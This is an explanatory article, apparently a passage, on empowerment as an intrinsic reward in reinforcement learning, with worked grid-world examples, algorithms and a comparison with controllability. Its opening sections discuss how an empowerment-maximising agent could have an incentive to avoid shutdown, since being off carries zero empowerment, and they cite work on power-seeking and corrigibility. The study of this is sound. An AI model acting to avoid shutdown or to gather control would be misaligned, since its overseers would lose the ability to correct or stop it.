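# Empowerment in Reinforcement Learning: Measuring Control, and Whether Maximising It Makes Agents Seek Dangerous Control

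## Background: agents, rewards and information

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could influence what happens to it next. It comes from information theory, is measured in bits, and requires no description of a task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as something that animals and robots might usefully maximise when they have nothing more specific to do. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, have since used empowerment itself as a reward.

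If an agent's only reward is for being in control, what does it do, and does it stop people from switching it off? Intuitively it would, since an agent that is switched off controls nothing. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "in control" means and how the model represents the off switch.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hiker to distinguish being in control from exerting control. A hiker who climbs to a summit and stays there, with trails leading down on every side, is in control, while one who picks a trail and walks down it is exerting control. An agent whose reward is empowerment in the original sense resembles the hiker who stays on the summit, because its reward at each moment depends on how much control is available from its current position, whether or not it uses any.

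### A robot on nine squares

For example, a robot moves around a three-by-three grid of squares with a charging point in the north-west corner. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on. At each time step it takes one of five *actions*, which are to move north, south, east or west, or to stay put. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The floor is slippery, so one move in ten fails. From the centre, the action "east" therefore takes the robot to the eastern square with probability 0.9 and leaves it in the centre with probability 0.1. The probabilities of reaching each next state, for every state and action, are called the *transition probabilities*.

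A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Go west as far as the wall, then north, then stay" is a policy, and so is picking an action at random on every square. The *reward* is a single number that the agent receives after each action, for instance 1 if the robot ends a step at the charging point and 0 otherwise.

States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so if the robot's wheels slip more when its battery is low, the state must include the battery level as well as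 the square. If the agent can observe only part of the state, for example because its camera cannot see the far corner, the model becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, also uses this extension.

Many of these problems have no natural last step, and a sum of rewards that runs forever can be infinite. The usual solution is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^(k−1), where the *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that sits at the charging point and collects 1 per step forever has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From the opposite corner, four moves away, the best possible total is 7.29 if no move fails. With γ = 0.5, the two totals are 2 and 0.25. Starting in the far corner therefore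 reduces the total by about a quarter when γ = 0.9 and by seven-eighths when γ = 0.5. The discount factor sets the agent's *horizon*, which is how far ahead it takes rewards into account. A measure of control needs a horizon too, because the best position for influencing the next second may be a poor one for influencing the next hour.

### Switching the robot off

If we add an off switch in the south-east corner, pressing it sends the robot to a tenth state, "off", in which every action leads back to "off" and every reward is 0. An *absorbing state* is one that no action can get the agent out of. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls it a terminal state and distinguishes it from a state where the agent can stay for ever but can also leave, as the robot can on the centre square.

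Shutdown is modelled this way partly for mathematical convenience. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze, as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero. This lets them use the same mathematics for episodic and endless tasks. Work on AI safety uses the same method to model an agent's shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that models of tasks often represent shutdown with a terminal state, and they give the "game over" screen in Pac-Man as an example. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives its agent a shutdown action that leads with certainty to a null state, where the reward is always 0.

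This modelling choice is also roughly realistic. A machine without power cannot act, and if it cannot restart itself, it stays off unless something else restarts it.

Whether an absorbing state is worth avoiding depends on the reward. If somebody switches off a robot at the charging point after three rewards, its return is 2.71 instead of 10, so it does better by staying on. But if the reward is −1 for every step on which the robot is running, running for ever is worth −10 and being off is worth 0, so the best policy is to head for the switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an earlier design that does this, and observes that such an agent is fairly safe but not much use, because it shuts down when it should be working. In both cases, the best policy depends on whether running is worth more or less than zero, the value of being off. Empowerment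 is never negative, and the argument that an empowerment maximiser would resist shutdown starts from this fact.

Shutdown does not have to be absorbing either. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot collects drink cans in an office. If its battery runs flat, it shuts down and waits to be rescued, at a reward of −3, then carries on with a full charge. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave but can move about in freely, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland ranks far above "off" in a theorem that counts an agent's options, although people outside are about equally safe from an agent in either. This matters for any measure of control, because such a measure picks up what the agent can still do after shutdown.

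### Influence in bits

Putting a number on control takes three ideas from information theory, and a coin is enough to explain them.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit because one yes-or-no answer settles how it fell. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome and also its weight in the average. For n equally likely outcomes, this equals log₂ n, so eight equally likely squares have an entropy of 3 bits.

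*Mutual information* measures how much of that uncertainty one variable removes about another. Suppose Ann flips a fair coin and calls out the result to Ben, who can't see it. If Ben always hears correctly, he gains 1 bit. If he mishears half the time, he gains nothing. If he mishears one call in ten, he gains 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. If he mishears every call, he gains 1 bit again, because he can reverse what he hears. Mutual information depends only on how reliably the two variables are connected, not on what the words mean.

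Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment*, the companion to their other 2005 paper, that mutual information has a drawback as a measure of influence because it is symmetric. We learn as much about the coin from what Ben hears as we learn about what Ben hears from the coin. Two people who read the same thermometer share information, though neither affects the other. *Channel capacity*, by contrast, assumes that the sender has complete control over the input.

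Now suppose Ann chooses what to call instead of flipping the coin. The channel is the set of probabilities for what Ben hears, given what she calls. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing her calls can achieve. If Ben mishears one call in ten, Ann does best by calling each side half the time, and the capacity is 0.53 bits per call. If she calls heads nine times in ten, only 0.21 bits per call get through. If she always calls heads, no information gets through, but the capacity is still 0.53 bits because she could have chosen differently. The best split can also be uneven. If Ben always hears "heads" correctly but mistakes "tails" for "heads" half the time, Ann does best by calling tails two times in five, which gets 0.32 bits per call across.

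The robot corresponds to Ann. Its actions correspond to her calls, the state it ends up in some steps later to what Ben hears, and the slippery floor to the bad line. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel from actions to later states. A robot that sits still all day can have high empowerment, like the hiker on the summit. The number of available actions does not determine empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent with a hundred different actions that all have the same result, as far as the agent can perceive, so it has no control at all. The state "off" is an extreme case, with an empowerment of 0.

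### Rewards that come from no task

The charging point is a goal that a designer chose, whereas empowerment is an intrinsic reward. Psychologists call a motivation *intrinsic* when it drives an activity for its own sake, as curiosity about something new does. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a 2015 experiment on human adults, contrasts intrinsic motivations with extrinsic ones such as food or the avoidance of pain.

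In machine learning, "intrinsic" has a narrower sense. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (2018) describes an intrinsic reward as one that the program can compute as it runs from the states, actions or events it has experienced, without advance knowledge of any particular task. A designer can add such a reward to a task reward or use it alone. A person still writes the formula, so the agent does not choose its own reward. Sutton and Barto treat the reward calculation as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it at will.

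The survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* (2018) follows Oudeyer and Kaplan in dividing these rewards into knowledge-based ones, which depend on how well the agent can predict its surroundings, and competence-based ones, which depend on what it can do. Artificial curiosity, an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is knowledge-based. It bases the agent's reward on how boring its surroundings are to learn about, which steers the agent away from places that are fully predictable or pure noise.

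Empowerment fits more naturally with competence, though it rewards neither practice nor learning. In *Empowerment*, a long introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that the measure is meant to identify preferred states once the agent knows how its immediate surroundings work, and they regard it as a complement to curiosity. Empowerment gives an agent no reason to explore if it has high empowerment where it is, even if it knows very little about the rest of the world.

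Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not the means of achieving it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, may find a way to take them and still lose the game. This advice counts against rewarding control, which is a means to nearly every goal. An agent rewarded only for control may keep gathering it long after it has stopped being useful. But the advice assumes that somebody has a goal to specify, and empowerment was first proposed for situations in which nobody does.

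### Where empowerment came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, came to the problem from biology. A single wrong action can kill an animal in a hostile world, and populations are often very small, so they doubted that a species could learn what to do in every situation through deaths alone. They conjectured that animals might also follow a general-purpose guide that works within a lifetime. It would have to be *local*, requiring neither a long history of experience nor knowledge of the world at large, and *universal*, the same function for every species and body. Homeostasis, by which organisms regulate quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, is only partly universal. The mechanism is general, but evolution has to determine which variables each kind of organism regulates.

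The idea of empowerment came from asking what some more specific measures have in common. Sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and money in a person's bank account all increase what their possessor can do. Players of the board game Othello had already learned that, other things being equal, it helps to have many moves available, which they call mobility. But different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results on different occasions, so empowerment is measured by channel capacity, which accounts for both, rather than by a plain count of actions.

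Klyubin and colleagues summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), proposes empowerment as a guide for behaviour wherever evolution has not yet established a more specific drive. Salge and colleagues illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing the whole course of their lives with and without it. The biological claim remains a hypothesis, and Salge and colleagues say the work on empowerment does not yet settle it.

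The 2005 paper that proposed empowerment already linked it to power and survival. It recommends that somebody who does not know what to do choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". A footnote explains that a predator could be added to one of the paper's simulated mazes by assuming that all the agent's actions have the same effect once it has been eaten, which reduces its empowerment to zero. Salge and colleagues later wrote that maximising empowerment provides a natural drive for death aversion. They saw this as an advantage of the measure, as one would for a theory of how animals stay alive.

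## How empowerment is defined and calculated

To calculate the empowerment of a state, we need a list of possible actions, the probabilities of their outcomes and a number of steps to look ahead. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that can carry out any sequence of n actions, and they measure how much information about the sequence could appear in the agent's sensor n steps later. If the sensor shows the whole state, the *n-step empowerment* of a state s is

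Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | S₀ = s)

Here S₀ = s means that the agent starts in state s. A₁…Aₙ is the sequence of actions, and Sₙ is the state after the last action. I( ; ) is the mutual information between the action sequence and that final state, in bits. A distribution p(a₁…aₙ) gives a probability to every possible sequence, and "max" means the largest mutual information over all such distributions, which is the channel capacity. The maximisation doesn't change the transition probabilities, since they belong to the environment.

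The mutual information is also a difference between two entropies:

I = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A₁…Aₙ, s)

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know what the agent did, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who does. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. A robot that can only roll a die has varied outcomes, with an entropy of 2.58 bits. But knowing that it rolled the die doesn't help predict the number, so the second entropy is also 2.58 bits and the difference is 0.

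Calculating empowerment also requires deciding what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent itself can perceive. They give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. If the agent's sensor registers only which page is showing at the end, the two actions have the same outcome, but if it also registers the feeling of the hand moving, the outcomes differ.

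Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its starting state. Suppose a robot can flip a light switch or leave it alone. If it knows whether the light is on, it can choose whether the light ends up on or off, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't know, and on and off are equally likely, the light is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the robot does, so a calculation that ignores the starting state gives 0. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that taking more of the current state into account never lowers average empowerment. To guide behaviour, empowerment has to be calculated separately for each state, as *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* also notes.

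### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so the second entropy is 0 and only H(Sₙ | s) remains. This entropy is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, which the agent can arrange by choosing suitable probabilities for its action sequences. The empowerment of a state is then log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach from it in n steps.

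A robot on a five-by-five grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put, and it never slips. From the centre, it can reach five squares in one step, including the one it is on, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

| Steps ahead | Squares reachable from the centre | Empowerment at the centre (bits) | Squares reachable from a corner | Empowerment in a corner (bits) |
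|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.39 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

Klyubin and colleagues calculate that on a grid without walls, a robot can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares within n steps, wherever it starts, so every square has the same empowerment. Walls around a five-by-five grid create differences between squares, which depend on the horizon. With a horizon of one step, the nine inner squares all have 2.32 bits. With two steps, the centre alone has the highest empowerment. With eight steps, the robot can get from any square to any other, so the differences disappear.

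These figures also depend on what counts as the outcome. The robot has 25 possible two-step sequences, but from the centre they lead to only 13 different squares. If the outcome were the robot's whole path instead of its final square, all 25 sequences would count separately and empowerment at the centre would be 4.64 bits.

### Unreliable actions

Suppose a robot has two actions, left and right, and a wiring fault swaps their outcomes 10% of the time. This is the same channel as Ann's bad line to Ben, so the robot's empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

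Slipperiness also reduces empowerment on the nine-square floor. On a dry floor, a robot on the centre square would have a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits. When each move fails one time in ten, this drops to 1.92 bits. The action distribution that achieves this maximum gives each of the four moves a probability of about 20% and "stay" 18%. "Stay" is less likely because a failed move also leaves the robot on the centre square.

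*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) interprets empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of outcomes an agent can bring about. Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment gives that number. The robot on the slippery floor has as much control as 3.8 perfectly reliable options would give it, and the robot with the wiring fault has as much as 1.4 would.

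### Why random actions are a poor test

Empowerment is calculated by maximising the mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes, because the simpler method of letting the agent act at random can understate its control. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. If the agent picks at random, it nearly always ends up in state 1, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, even though the agent can reliably choose between two outcomes. The channel capacity is 1 bit, because the maximising distribution gives the action leading to state 2 a probability of one half and divides the other half among the remaining 99. Adding a thousand more copies of the redundant action would not change this result.

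Jung and colleagues also work through an example with three states and two actions. State 3 is absorbing, so its empowerment is 0 at every horizon. From state 2, the two actions have different outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit at a horizon of one step. At a horizon of five steps there are 32 action sequences, and many of them end in state 3. If the agent chooses actions at random, the mutual information between the sequence and the final state falls to 0.19 bits, but empowerment, which is the channel capacity, stays at 1 bit.

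A state from which most courses of action lead to a dead end can have as much empowerment as a safe one if the agent can reliably avoid the dead end.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In a world with noise, we have to search for the best distribution. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto developed independently in 1972. It treats each action sequence as if it were a single action, and it works as follows:

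1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action a, calculate how distinctive its outcomes are. This number, d(a), is the sum over all outcomes s′ of p(s′ | a) × log₂[p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], where p(s′) is the overall probability of s′ under the current distribution of actions.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power of d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
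4. Recalculate d(a) and take its average over the new distribution. This average is the current estimate of empowerment. If it has barely changed, stop, and otherwise go back to step 3.

For example, a robot on very slippery ground has two actions. "Stay" always works, but "east" works only half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The algorithm starts by giving each action a probability of 0.5. "Stay" then has a distinctiveness of 0.415 bits and "east" only 0.208, because half the time "east" has the same result as "stay". The first adjustment lowers the probability of "east" to 0.464, and the second to 0.441. The probability eventually settles at 0.4, where both actions have a distinctiveness of 0.322 bits, which is the robot's empowerment. The algorithm starts with an even distribution because each adjustment multiplies an action's current probability, so an action that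 started at 0 would stay there.

In a deterministic world, a single adjustment is enough. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) proves that this adjustment divides the probability of each sequence by the number of sequences with the same outcome. At the centre of the five-by-five grid, five of the 25 two-step sequences bring the robot back to where it started, and one takes it two squares north. Choosing all sequences with equal probability gives 3.54 bits. After one adjustment, all 13 reachable squares are equally likely, which gives the exact empowerment of 3.70 bits.

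The algorithm is reliable only in small worlds. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, and the whole calculation must be repeated for every state. The number of states also rises sharply once the world contains objects that can move. Mohamed and Rezende consider agents that see images, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, which is more than 10¹²⁰. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) conclude in *Efficient Empowerment* that the algorithm is too slow to run on a robot while the robot is acting.

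Continuous quantities such as positions and speeds cause a further difficulty. Without noise, any two different pushes lead to slightly different positions, so every action has its own outcome and all states get the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their simulations, which can represent the limited precision of a real robot's sensors or motors. The absolute number of bits then depends partly on how much noise the designer adds. Zhao and colleagues note in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) that, even with noise, the exact capacity of a continuous channel is known only in a few special cases, such as linear systems with Gaussian noise.

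### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende avoid listing all the states by turning the problem around. If an agent has a lot of control, somebody who sees where it started and where it ended up should be able to work out what it did. They train a neural network, the *decoder*, to make this guess. For a start s and an outcome s′, it gives a probability q(a | s, s′) to each action sequence a. Then

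I(A ; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + the average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

where the average is over the sequences that the agent actually tries and the outcomes that follow. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*. It can never exceed the true mutual information, and it equals it when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right.

For example, the robot with the wiring fault chooses left and right equally often, so H(A | s) is 1 bit. When the robot is on the left, the best possible decoder gives "left" a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm is then −0.47, so the bound is 0.53 bits, which is the true value. An overconfident decoder that gives "left" a probability of 0.99 is heavily penalised when it is wrong, and its bound is only 0.32 bits. A decoder that always gives both actions a probability of 0.5 has a bound of 0.

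Training alternates between two steps. The decoder learns from recorded examples to identify the action sequence that led to each outcome. Then the distribution from which the agent draws its sequences shifts towards those the decoder can identify. Neither step requires the transition probabilities, because the agent can try an action sequence and observe what happens. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the sequence instead of exponentially.

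Mohamed and Rezende tested the method against the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in worlds of up to 400 states, which are small enough for an exact calculation. Their networks received only images of the worlds, but both methods found the highest empowerment in the same locations. In a world of two connected rooms, the correlation between the estimates and the true values rounded to 1.00. This is good evidence for small static worlds, but nobody can make the same comparison in large ones, because the exact answer is unavailable. A low estimate there may mean that the agent has little control, or only that the decoder is poor.

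The same approach works for skills. A *skill* is a learned policy that the agent selects with a code z, and different codes should lead to recognisably different outcomes. A classifier predicts the code from the outcome. If there are eight equally likely skills and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 1, that outcome contributes log₂(1 ÷ ⅛) = 3 bits. A probability of one half contributes 2 bits, and a probability of one eighth, which is no better than chance, contributes nothing. The average is again a lower bound. The number of skills also limits it, so with eight skills it can't exceed 3 bits, however much the agent could do. The SEE algorithm in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is based on a classifier of this kind, but with a continuous range of skills.

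### Available control and exerted control

The maximum in the definition is *potential empowerment*, the most control that an agent could exert from a state. The mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves is *effective empowerment*. The potential kind is a property of the state alone, while the effective kind also depends on the behaviour. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, separated potential from actual information flow, and Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, express the distinction in terms of skills:

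E_eff(π, s) = I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s)

E_pot(s) = max over π of E_eff(π, s)

Z is a code that the agent draws uniformly at random, and π is a policy that depends on the code. Drawing codes uniformly doesn't really restrict the agent, because several codes can select the same behaviour to make it more common. S₊ is a future state. Ji and colleagues look a random number of steps ahead rather than exactly n, and the discount factor γ sets the average number of steps. With γ = 0.9, the average is about ten.

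Three robots start at the centre of the five-by-five grid, again with a fixed two-step horizon. The first always goes north twice, so its effective empowerment is 0 bits. The second acts at random and has an effective empowerment of 3.54 bits. The third chooses its sequences so that all 13 reachable squares are equally likely, which gives it an effective empowerment of 3.70 bits. All three have a potential empowerment of 3.70 bits because they start on the same square.

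Much of the research on learning skills maximises effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting state. An agent trained this way learns to do many distinguishable things from that state but has no incentive to look for a better one. From here on, "empowerment" alone means potential empowerment.

### Fixed sequences and policies that react

In the original definition, the agent chooses all n actions in advance and doesn't change them in response to what it observes. This is *open-loop* control. A *closed-loop* agent uses what it has observed so far to choose each action.

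For example, a robot might face two doors, with one button for each. A light flashes red or green at random, then goes out. If the flash is red, each button opens its own door, and if it is green, each opens the other door. The outcome is the room the robot ends up in. If the robot must choose a button before the light flashes, both rooms are equally likely whichever button it chooses, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can see the flash first, it can choose its room, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

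Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that empowerment would differ little in most situations between an agent that follows a fixed, open-loop sequence of actions and one that reacts to each state. They used open-loop sequences because the calculations are much simpler. In a deterministic world there is no difference, since the agent can predict everything it would see. But *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a noisy grid world where the choice changes which location has the highest empowerment. An agent in the middle of this world risks being sent back to a starting point, and if it follows a fixed sequence, the risk grows rapidly with the sequence's length. Open-loop empowerment is therefore highest in a corridor in the top-left corner, whereas empowerment is highest in the middle when the agent can react to each state. An agent that used the open-loop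 measure would go to the corridor even if it was able to react.

Allowing the agent to react complicates the mathematics, because its actions then depend on the world as well as affecting it. Ordinary mutual information is symmetric, so it would also count the world's influence on the agent. Capdepuy instead used *directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990. At each step, it counts only what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already reveal. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) starts from this version. Using skills is simpler, because the agent draws the code before it starts. Nothing that happens later can affect the code, so ordinary mutual information is enough.

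Closed-loop empowerment cannot be lower than open-loop empowerment over the same period. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that a fixed sequence of actions is a policy that ignores observations, so the policies considered in the closed-loop maximum include every fixed sequence.

### The objective of an empowerment maximiser

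The distribution of actions that achieves the maximum is used to score a state and does not describe how an agent that seeks high scores will behave. Salge and colleagues emphasise that such an agent only works out how it *could* affect the world. At the centre of the grid, the scoring distribution would take the robot to all 13 squares equally often. But if the robot's reward is two-step empowerment, it stays at the centre, because every other square has a lower score.

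Empowerment alone therefore doesn't tell an agent what to do, and a separate rule has to turn scores into actions. Karl and colleagues describe the simplest one, which is to predict the next state for each action and choose the action that leads to the highest score. The more general solution is to treat the score as a reward and use reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues define the resulting policy as the one that maximises

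the expected value of E_pot(s₀) + γ E_pot(s₁) + γ² E_pot(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the agent visits. An *empowerment maximiser*, from here on, is an agent with this objective. A state in which all actions have the same outcome contributes nothing to the sum.

Suppose a robot starts in a corner of the five-by-five grid, with two-step empowerment as the score and γ = 0.9. If it stays there, it collects 2.58 bits at every step, for a discounted total of 25.8. If it walks diagonally to the centre and stays there, its score rises from 2.58 to 3.00, 3.46, 3.58 and then 3.70. The discounted total is 35.0, the highest any policy can achieve.

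The horizon of the score sets how far ahead the agent measures its control in one state, and the discount factor of the sum sets how much weight it gives to its control in later states. Ji and colleagues use γ for both, but a designer can set them separately. The discount factor matters when the route to a better place leads through a worse one. Suppose a narrow passage connects a small room to a large hall. An agent that only compares neighbouring states may never leave the room, because its score would drop as it entered the passage. An agent that maximises the discounted sum will go through to the hall if the discount factor is high enough for the later gain to outweigh the temporary loss.

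## How empowerment differs from controllability in control theory

Control engineers have had their own definition of control, *controllability*, since Rudolf Kálmán introduced it in 1960. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) describes empowerment as a generalisation of controllability. For simple machines, we can calculate empowerment from a matrix that control engineers use. But the two measures can differ on which of two machines has more control, and empowerment depends on several settings that controllability doesn't need.

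### The rank test

A system is controllable over a period of time if, for any starting state and any target state, some input takes it from one to the other within that period. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) gives this definition and Kálmán's test for linear systems, in which the next state is A times the current state plus B times the input. The matrix A describes how the system changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the input. If the state consists of n numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The columns of B give the effect of the latest input on the state, those of AB give the effect of the input one step earlier, and so on. The rank is the number of independent directions in which these inputs can move the state.

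For example, the state of a cart on a frictionless rail consists of its position and its speed. At each step, the position changes by the current speed, and the motor adds its push to the speed. The latest push has changed only the speed, so B is (0, 1), while a push one step earlier has also changed the position, so AB is (1, 1). The two vectors point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. Starting from rest, a push of +1 followed by a push of −1 moves it one unit along the rail and leaves it at rest.

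Now suppose two identical carts receive the same radio signal. If they start at the same speed, no signal can change the distance between them. The rank is therefore still 2, although their joint state has four numbers, so the system is uncontrollable.

Controllability is a yes-or-no property of the whole system. It doesn't account for noise or how much force is needed, so a controllable cart is still controllable with a motor a thousand times weaker.

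### Observability

A system is *observable* if its inputs and sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state. The cart is observable if it has a position sensor, because two readings in a row give its speed. It is not observable with only a speed sensor, because the readings don't show where it started.

Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as essentially a combination of controllability and observability. A change counts towards empowerment only if the agent can both cause and perceive it. They explain that in control theory both terms refer to a count of dimensions, whereas empowerment can take any value from zero upwards and also applies to nonlinear systems.

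The analogy is useful, but a system can be controllable and observable and still have no empowerment at a given horizon. The cart with a position sensor has both properties, yet its one-step empowerment is 0 because a push takes two steps to affect the position. Observability allows a series of readings, whereas empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it uses only the final reading.

### One input and one outcome

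To grade control in bits, suppose the agent's action is a number a and the outcome is

s′ = c + b·a + z

where c is the outcome if the agent does nothing, b is the *gain*, which says how strongly the action affects the outcome, and z is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The agent can draw its actions from any distribution in which the average of a² is at most P. Engineers call P the *power*. The capacity follows in three steps:

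1. For someone who knows the action, only the noise is uncertain. Its entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²).
2. For someone who does not know the action, the outcome has a variance of at most b²P + σ². A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so the entropy of the outcome is at most ½ log₂(2πe(b²P + σ²)). The agent reaches this maximum by drawing its actions from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance P.
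3. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, so the empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + b²P/σ²).

With a gain of 1 and a noise variance of 1, a power of 3 gives 1 bit, 15 gives 2 bits and 63 gives 3 bits, so each further bit takes roughly four times the power.

The result does not depend on the constant c. In a linear system, the current state affects the outcome only through c, so every state has the same empowerment. An empowerment maximiser in such a system would have no reason to go anywhere, unless it met a wall or some other limit.

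### Several directions at once

Most machines can move in more than one direction. Suppose a boat has an engine for moving forwards and backwards, with a gain of 2, and a weaker thruster for moving sideways, with a gain of 1. The noise variance is 1 in both directions. If the boat has a total power of P to divide between them, its empowerment is the largest possible value of

½ log₂(1 + 4P₁) + ½ log₂(1 + P₂), where P₁ + P₂ = P

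*Water-filling* finds the best division of power. We imagine two connected tanks whose floors are at height σ²/b², which is 0.25 for the engine and 1 for the thruster. We pour in an amount of water equal to P, and the depth in each tank is the power that direction should get. The first 0.75 units all go to the engine, which gives 1 bit. With 2.75 units, the surface rises to 2, so the engine gets 1.75 units and the thruster gets 1, for a total of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits. Giving all the power to the engine would achieve only 1.79 bits.

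In many machines, one motor affects several quantities at once. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, then finds combinations of inputs that each move the state in a separate direction, and its singular values are the gains. (Salge and colleagues print the formula with the singular values unsquared, but they have to be squared to agree with the case of a single input.)

### The controllability Gramian

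Control engineers also have graded measures of control, which they base on the energy that a movement takes. For a machine that moves in steps, the *controllability Gramian* over n steps is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aⁿ⁻¹B)(Aⁿ⁻¹B)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of states, and a large eigenvalue means that moving in that direction takes little energy. For the cart over two steps, the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38. If the squares of its pushes add up to at most 1, the states it can reach from rest form an ellipse. As *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control* (2016) explains, the lengths of the axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues, which in this case are 1.62 and 0.62.

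These square roots are also the gains of the channel from pushes to final states, so we can calculate empowerment by water-filling over the eigenvalues of the Gramian if the noise in the final state is equally strong in every direction. With a noise variance of 1 and a total power of 5, the cart's empowerment is exactly 2 bits. If the total power is below 2.24, all of it goes to the easier direction. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby derive a similar result for linear systems in continuous time, including systems with noisy sensors that register only part of the state.

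### Strong in one direction or weak in two

The same formula shows that empowerment and controllability can rank systems differently. Suppose one boat has an engine with a gain of 4 but cannot move sideways, while another has two motors with a gain of 1 each. Summers and colleagues list several ways to reduce the Gramian to a single number. The table compares four of them with empowerment, for a noise variance of 1.

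| Measure | One strong engine | Two weak motors |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable? | No | Yes |
| Rank of the Gramian | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of eigenvalues (trace) | 16 | 2 |
| Logarithm of the determinant | −∞ | 0 |
| Empowerment at P = 2 (bits) | 2.52 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment at P = 60 (bits) | 4.95 | 4.95 |
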